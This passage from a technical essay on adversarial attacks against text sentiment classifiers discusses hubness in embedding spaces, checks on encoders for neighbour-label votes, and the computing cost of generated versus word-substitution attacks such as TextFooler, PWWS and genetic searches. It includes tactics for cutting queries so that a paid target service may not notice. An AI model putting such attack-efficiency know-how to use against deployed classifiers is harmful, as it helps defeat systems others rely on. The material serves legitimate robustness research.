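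Other detectors use the same idea. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) estimates how common a text's vector is among the target's own features, and *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses models trained to fill in missing words. So the target's features can help find unusual texts, even though neighbours' labels in that feature space are unreliable.

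All this evidence comes from altered text. If the off-manifold view also holds for text generated from scratch, reviews the target gets wrong will be farther from real reviews than those it gets right, and a filter based on distance would remove many successful attacks. If the opposite view holds, the two groups will be about equally close to real reviews, distance will do little to tell them apart, and training the target on more real data should make the attack less successful. Both may be true of the same generator, since Ren and colleagues' discriminators push its texts towards real reviews and the adversarial loss may push them away.

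Stutz and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples from the manifold made a classifier more accurate on ordinary images, although the benefit shrank when the generative model matched the data poorly. Retraining on generated reviews did not make Ren and colleagues' classifier noticeably more accurate on ordinary ones. The generated reviews may therefore have been mostly off the manifold, or only a rough approximation to it.

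### Distances and hubs in high dimensions

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all random vectors can be about equally far apart, so a small error in the distances can change which ones count as nearest. For example, when vectors have two entries, both independent standard Gaussian numbers, the distance between two random vectors averages about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 768 such entries, the average is about 39, but the standard deviation is still only about 1. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay, 2024) describes the same geometry as a thin shell, with almost all the points at about the same distance from the centre. The effect is weaker for real text vectors because their entries are correlated.

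Small differences in position also turn some points into hubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In the 768-entry example, a typical vector has a length of 27.7. A vector of length 26.3 is on average 38.2 from a random vector, and one of length 29.1 is on average 40.2 away. Distances vary by only about 1 around these averages, so the shorter vector appears in far more lists of nearest neighbours than the longer one, which may appear in none.

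*GICDM* (2026) measured this in several feature spaces used to evaluate image generators. Even in the least affected space, the top 1% of images appeared among other images' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% of images never appeared. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear a little over twice as often as average, and under 1% of images would never appear.

*Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) compared several text encoders on descriptions of piano performances and found significant hubs with most of them, but not with BGE. With the encoder ADA and four neighbours per text, a quarter of all places in the neighbour lists would have had to be reassigned for every text to appear equally often. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), cosine similarity does not remove the problem, but topic clusters in real text weaken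 hubs near the overall centre.

A hub with the wrong label harms a neighbours' vote much more than an ordinary mislabelled review does, because it votes on so many generated texts. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) sorts the remedies for hubs into centring, which moves the average vector to the origin, and scaling, which adjusts distances to make hubs less dominant.

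### Checking the choice of encoder

Before using an encoder, a tester can try it on pairs of reviews, some with the same sentiment and some with opposite sentiment, matched for word overlap as in Frias's test. The reviews can be real or written for the purpose, and the pairs should include swapped roles, sarcasm and different topics. Someone who didn't choose the settings should write some of the pairs. Frias tried a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap. Its accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful rewrites, was 75% on one set of texts but 53% on another from a separate writing session.

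Hubs are easy to find by counting how often each reference text appears as a neighbour. If 10,000 generated reviews each have five neighbours in a reference set of 10,000, each reference text appears five times on average. A real review that appears 200 times is worth reading carefully, since an error in its label would affect 200 votes.

The tester should then repeat the comparison with a second encoder of a different size and design. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that word-level attacks on text classifiers worked well only when the target's word vectors had as many dimensions as those of the model the attack was made for. An error specific to one model may therefore disappear in another. Le Bronnec and colleagues report that other encoders gave precision and recall results consistent with GPT-2's, but those scores are averages over thousands of texts, and a single review's neighbours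 could still change with the encoder.

If the two encoders disagree about a review's label, a person should read the review. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine of Frias's encoder configurations failed when reversals of meaning kept the wording and restatements changed it. People should also read a random sample of the reviews where the encoders agree.

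## What the comparison costs, and why perturbation-based attacks pay more

Comparing a text with real examples takes computing time to produce the text, encode it as a vector, and search the reference set for the nearest vectors. A text written from scratch needs one encoding and one search, after it is finished. An attack that edits a real review may try hundreds of candidate versions before it settles on one, and it has to encode them all if it uses the comparison to choose among them.

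### Generating the texts

Ren and colleagues needed about an hour to train their generator on Rotten Tomatoes and about three hours on IMDB. They then timed it on 1,000 texts, along with two attacks that edit existing reviews. The generator took 0.014 seconds per text, TextBugger 0.05 seconds, and a gradient method 0.7 seconds.

The generator is the fastest of the three per text, but it has to be trained first. If training takes $t$ seconds, another method takes $a$ seconds per text and the generator takes $b$, the generator saves time overall only after $t/(a-b)$ texts. With one hour of training, that is 3,600/(0.05 − 0.014), or 100,000 texts, against TextBugger and about 5,200 against the gradient method. With three hours, it is 300,000 and about 15,700.

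TextBugger could edit all 10,662 reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset in about nine minutes, and all 50,000 in the IMDB dataset in 42 minutes. The generator therefore saves time over TextBugger only if a tester wants far more texts than there are reviews to edit, which is the case Ren and colleagues have in mind. The gradient method would take about two hours on Rotten Tomatoes, so the generator is faster there even if the tester needs only one text per review.

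The gradient method also fails more often, changing the classifier's answer on 25.7% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, compared with 90.2% for texts generated from scratch. If its time of 0.7 seconds is an average over all attempts, each success takes 2.7 seconds, and the generator's total time matches the gradient method's after about 1,300 successful texts.

These figures are approximate. Ren and colleagues do not say which hardware or dataset they used for the timings, and the dataset matters because IMDB reviews are much longer than those from Rotten Tomatoes. They timed the generator rewriting existing reviews, but writing from scratch should take no longer because it skips the generator's encoder. The hardware must be at least six years old by now, but a newer processor would not change the break-even points if it sped up training and all three attacks equally. A tester who uses a ready-made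 language model avoids the training but needs more computing time for each text.

### Looking up the neighbours

The simplest way to find a text's neighbours is exact search, which compares its vector with every vector in the reference set. With $N$ reference texts and $d$ entries per vector, a search by cosine similarity takes $N \times d$ multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each) if all the vectors have length 1. The IMDB training set has 25,000 reviews, so searching it with 768-entry vectors takes about 19 million multiply-adds.

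Encoding the text takes far more computation than the search. The base version of BERT, which produces vectors of this size, has twelve layers with about 7.1 million weights each, or 85 million in total. Each weight is used in one multiply-add per token, so a review of 200 tokens needs about 17 billion multiply-adds, as many as nearly 900 searches. The attention mechanism, which compares the tokens with each other, adds a few per cent. The search would need as much computation as the encoding only if the reference set had about 22 million reviews. At four bytes per number, their vectors would need 68 gigabytes, compared with 77 megabytes for 25,000 reviews, so a tester might run out of memory first.

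For very large reference sets, approximate indexes save time by examining only some of the vectors. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, use a simple technique of this kind, locality-sensitive hashing. It gives every vector a short code of zeros and ones, and each digit records on which side of a random plane through the origin the vector lies. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ get the same digit with probability $P = 1 - \theta/\pi$, and the same code of $m$ digits with probability $P^m$. An index can keep $L$ tables of codes, each with its own random planes, and compare a new text only with reference texts that share its code in at least one table. It then misses a given neighbour with probability

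$$(1 - P^m)^L.$$

The five invented neighbours of the review with the charming cast had similarities from 0.74 to 0.84. The table shows how an index with 15 tables would treat the nearest and farthest of these, and how many unrelated reviews (with a similarity of 0) it would have to examine.

| Digits per code | Unrelated reviews examined | Neighbour at 0.84 missed | Neighbour at 0.74 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
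| 5 | 38% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 12% | 34% |

Short codes find nearly all the neighbours but leave much of the reference set to search. Long codes cut the work to about a fiftieth of an exact search, but miss on average just over one of the five neighbours, which could easily reverse a three-to-two vote. Other indexes, which group the vectors into clusters or link each vector to similar ones, also trade accuracy for speed. With 25,000 reviews the trade is not worthwhile, because the time saved is negligible compared with the time taken by the encoding's 17 billion multiply-adds.

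Preparing the reference set also takes computation, but the tester only has to do it once. The encoder has to process all 25,000 reviews. Density and coverage also require the radius of the ball around each review, which means comparing every review with every other. Those comparisons take about 480 billion multiply-adds, equivalent to encoding 28 more reviews.

### One check per text or one per candidate

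Because encoding takes most of the computation in the comparison, the total depends mainly on how many texts the tester has to encode. Checking 1,000 texts written from scratch takes 1,000 encodings. Suppose instead that an attack starts from 1,000 real reviews, tries 500 candidates for each, and accepts a candidate only if its neighbours have the right label. This takes 500,000 encodings. The numbers are illustrative, but the ratio between them is always the number of candidates per source text.

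On a processor that performs 10 trillion multiply-adds per second, the 1,000 encodings would take less than two seconds and the 500,000 about 14 minutes, a wait few testers would mind. But an encoder with 7 billion weights, the size of a small language model, would need about 19 hours for the candidates and just over two minutes for the texts from scratch. The difference also matters in adversarial training. Attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews once, with 500 candidates each, would take nearly six hours even with the BERT-size encoder, and some training methods repeat the attack many times.

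If the tester first has to encode the reference set of 25,000 real reviews, the totals rise to 26,000 and 525,000 encodings, and the ratio falls from 500 to about 20. In later experiments that reuse the same reference vectors, the ratio is 500 again.

### How many candidates the attacks try

Studies of attacks usually report the number of queries an attack makes to the target classifier. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several search methods with the same permitted word replacements and constraints. The table gives the results against BERT, using synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. The query counts are averages per successful attack, for short film reviews and for longer Yelp reviews.

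| Search method | Film reviews: queries | Film reviews: success | Yelp: queries | Yelp: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ranked by gradient | 24 | 53.4% | 94 | 53.7% |
| Words ranked by deletion | 40 | 54.0% | 238 | 54.3% |
| Greedy search | 69 | 59.4% | 1,480 | 63.2% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 303 | 65.8% | 9,674 | 67.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,063 | 65.6% | 8,257 | 62.1% |
| Particle swarm | 2,078 | 65.4% | 28,971 | 74.9% |

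The methods differ so much because they choose which words to replace in different ways. Ranking by deletion removes each word in turn, measures how much the classifier's confidence changes, then works through the words in order of importance, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Greedy search tries every replacement for every word, keeps the best one and starts again, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. Beam search does the same from several partly edited texts at once. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm keep a population of 60 edited texts and improve it for up to 20 rounds.

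Assuming 500 candidates is therefore much too high for a quick attack on a short review and much too low for a thorough attack on a long one. When Maheshwary and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB, whose reviews average 215 words, TextFooler used 1,130 queries per review and PWWS, another attack that replaces words with synonyms, used 1,584. The genetic algorithm used 7,945, and the particle swarm used 81,351. These attacks drew on different sources of replacement words, so their counts are less comparable than those in the table.

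Recent attacks on short texts tend to use fewer queries. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic algorithm called GAversary and compares it with two older attacks, A2T and BAE. On film reviews averaging 20 words, A2T used 14 to 18 queries per text, BAE 57 to 63 and GAversary 89 to 133, depending on the classifier. On news items of about 43 words, the three attacks used 25 to 218. Guo and colleagues allowed their attack 100 queries per review. At these rates, an attack that checked every candidate would need about 10 to 200 times as many encodings as text generated from scratch.

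### Queries are not encodings

A query count is only a rough guide to the number of encodings, and it can be too high or too low. Some queries do not involve a candidate. When an attack deletes a word to measure its importance, the shortened text will never be the final output, so nobody needs to check it. On Yelp, ranking by deletion used 144 more queries than ranking by gradient. This is close to the average length of a Yelp review (152 words), which suggests that most of the extra queries were deletions.

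More often, query counts are too low, because many attacks check a candidate before they query the target. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, a candidate built from WordNet synonyms reached the classifier only if its sentence vector was similar enough to the source's. Candidates that failed this check had already been encoded, but they do not appear in the query count.

The attack by Guo and colleagues goes further in this direction. At each step it replaces one word at random and scores the new candidate on its similarity to the source, the number of words changed, grammar and fluency. Scoring requires running the Universal Sentence Encoder, the language model GPT-2 and a grammar check. A partly random rule then determines whether the attack queries the target with that candidate. The attack may therefore encode well over 100 candidates on a budget of 100 queries. This makes sense if the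 target is a commercial service that charges for every query and might notice many similar texts, but the attacker's own computer has to do more work.

Running times support the view that queries often take less computation than the rest of an attack. Singh and colleagues timed attacks on a sample of film reviews. Against a small convolutional classifier, GAversary finished in 66 seconds and BAE in 666, although GAversary made about 50% more queries. BAE runs a BERT model to propose replacement words, whereas GAversary uses a fixed table of word vectors and has no constraint on sentence similarity. When the target was BERT, each query took longer, and the two attacks took about the same time.

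Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) measured nine attacks on short texts labelled with emotions. Against a BERT-type classifier, PWWS took 0.7 seconds per text, TextFooler 40.5, a particle swarm attack 73.8 and BERT-Attack 707.9. At BERT-Attack's rate, 1,000 texts would take more than eight days. PWWS was almost 60 times as fast as TextFooler even though it usually makes more queries, so the number of queries can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that TextFooler compares sentence vectors for its candidates and PWWS does not, though software differences may also have contributed.

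### When the extra cost disappears

An attack can search without checking its candidates and encode only the final text, which reduces the 500,000 encodings in the example to 1,000. It then has to replace the texts that fail. If half of all texts fail, a generator can write another 1,000 in 14 seconds at Ren and colleagues' speed, while the editing attack has to start 1,000 new searches and try another 500,000 candidates. Strict limits can reject many edited texts, as when TextFooler's success rate fell steeply under Morris and colleagues' tighter constraints.

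The comparison also adds little computation if the attack already encodes every candidate for a similarity constraint, as TextFooler does. The comparison can reuse those vectors, so it adds only a search, which takes about a thousandth as much computation as the encoding. But a general sentence encoder often places texts with opposite meanings close together. If the tester uses an encoder trained on sentiment for the vote instead, every candidate has to be encoded a second time.

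An editing attack may not need the neighbours, because it can compare each candidate with the source text. The source has a known label, its vector needs computing only once, and the comparison takes 768 multiply-adds instead of 19 million. The neighbours may add little, since a candidate that differs from its source in two or three words usually has a similar vector and therefore mostly the same neighbours. If the source is in the reference set, it also counts as a vote for its own label on every candidate, even one whose meaning the edit has reversed. A perturbation-based attack can therefore spend much more computation on the vote and get less information from it. The neighbours are more useful for checking whether the edited text still resembles something a reviewer would write.

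Some methods that start without a source text also need more than one check per text. Song and colleagues' image search tries many candidates for each picture. A text generator trained by reinforcement learning with a novelty reward, like that of Hong and colleagues, needs a feature vector for every text it generates during training. Training a generator in advance and leaving the comparison until the end reduces the number of encodings. Ren and colleagues' discriminators check the texts during training, but they need much less computation than BERT.

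### Making the checks cheaper

The simplest way to reduce computation is to run the fastest test first. An attack can discard replacements that are the wrong part of speech, or whose word vectors are too far from the original word's, before it encodes anything. Such rules also discard some good candidates, since a noun can sometimes replace a verb without harm. If the target classifier is small, the attack can also query it first and encode only the candidates that change its answer. However, the search may then spend most of its time on edits that mislead the classifier but would fail the comparison.

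A compromise is to check only the candidate that the attack keeps at each step. In Maheshwary and colleagues' tests, PWWS changed 5.2% of the words in an IMDB review, or about 11 of 215. Checking after each change would take about 11 encodings per review, compared with 1,584 queries. The true number would be somewhat higher, because the attack tries the next best replacement when a change fails the check. The attack may miss a candidate that scored slightly worse with the classifier but had better neighbours.

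Maheshwary and colleagues use hashing to save queries. They replace a word with each of its synonyms, encode the resulting candidates, and group those that share a hash code. The attack then queries only one candidate from each group, assuming that similar texts affect the classifier similarly. With PWWS's synonyms on IMDB, this method and a separate model that estimates which words matter together reduced the average number of queries from 1,584 to 563, while the success rate fell only from 97.5% to 96.4%.

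But the encoder still has to process every candidate that goes into a group. This may be why, across all experiments, the attack made 75% fewer queries but was only 50% faster. The grouping is also less reliable than the error formula suggests, because the formula gives the chance that two similar candidates get different codes in all 15 rounds of hashing, while the attack keeps only the round with the fewest groups. In a single round with five-digit codes, two candidates with a similarity of 0.95 end up in different groups about 41% of the time. Such an error only adds an extra query in this attack, but it could change the result of a neighbours' vote.

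A smaller encoder reduces the computation needed for each check. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) introduced A2T, which replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. A2T also ranks all the words with one gradient computation instead of deleting them one by one, so the attacker needs the target's weights. The attack is fast enough to use repeatedly in training, but finds fewer adversarial texts. In Singh and colleagues' tests on film reviews, A2T reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 59.8%, while GAversary, with more than seven times as many queries, reduced it to 19.5%. A tester who uses a smaller encoder for a neighbours' vote should check on a sample that the results are similar to the larger encoder's.

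Caching means storing each result in case the same text comes up again. Singh and colleagues suggest it for the target's responses, and it would work for sentence vectors too. Half a million vectors with 768 entries each take about 1.5 gigabytes. Caching doesn't reduce accuracy, but it only helps with exact repeats. A genetic algorithm that keeps recombining the same edits may produce many repeats, while a greedy search produces few.

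Attackers can also stop after a fixed number of queries. *BufferSearch* (2023) tests limits from 30 to 750 queries on short film reviews and from 100 to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp. With a low limit, an attack fails on the texts that are hardest to attack, so its successes may make the classifier's weaknesses look simpler than they are. The choice of attack matters more when queries are scarce. On 500 IMDB reviews, with 1,000 queries per review, Maheshwary and colleagues' method found at least 200 more adversarial texts than the best older method.

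Better searches reduce the number of candidates but don't cap it. The simpler latent-space search of Zhao and colleagues tries 100 candidates in every band of 0.01, so reaching TreeLSTM's average distance of 0.26 would take about 2,600 candidates per sentence. Their hybrid search is about four times as fast, so it would have needed about 650 if the time was proportional to the number of candidates. Each candidate avoided saves a decoding, a query and any encoding, but 650 checks per sentence is still far more than one.

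With texts generated from scratch, testers can also limit encoding to those that the target classifier doesn't give the intended label. This hardly helps with Ren and colleagues' generator, because the classifier disagreed with about nine tenths of its intended labels. It helps much more with an ordinary language model. In the example of 1,000 requested negative reviews, only 68 would need encoding. At that rate, the tester would have to generate about 14,700 texts to collect 1,000 apparent successes, but would need to encode only those 1,000.

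This shortcut misses texts on which the generator and the classifier made the same mistake. It also leaves no correctly classified texts to compare with the errors. Encoding a random sample of the other texts, perhaps another 1,000, would provide that comparison and still require far less computation than checking every candidate text in an editing attack.
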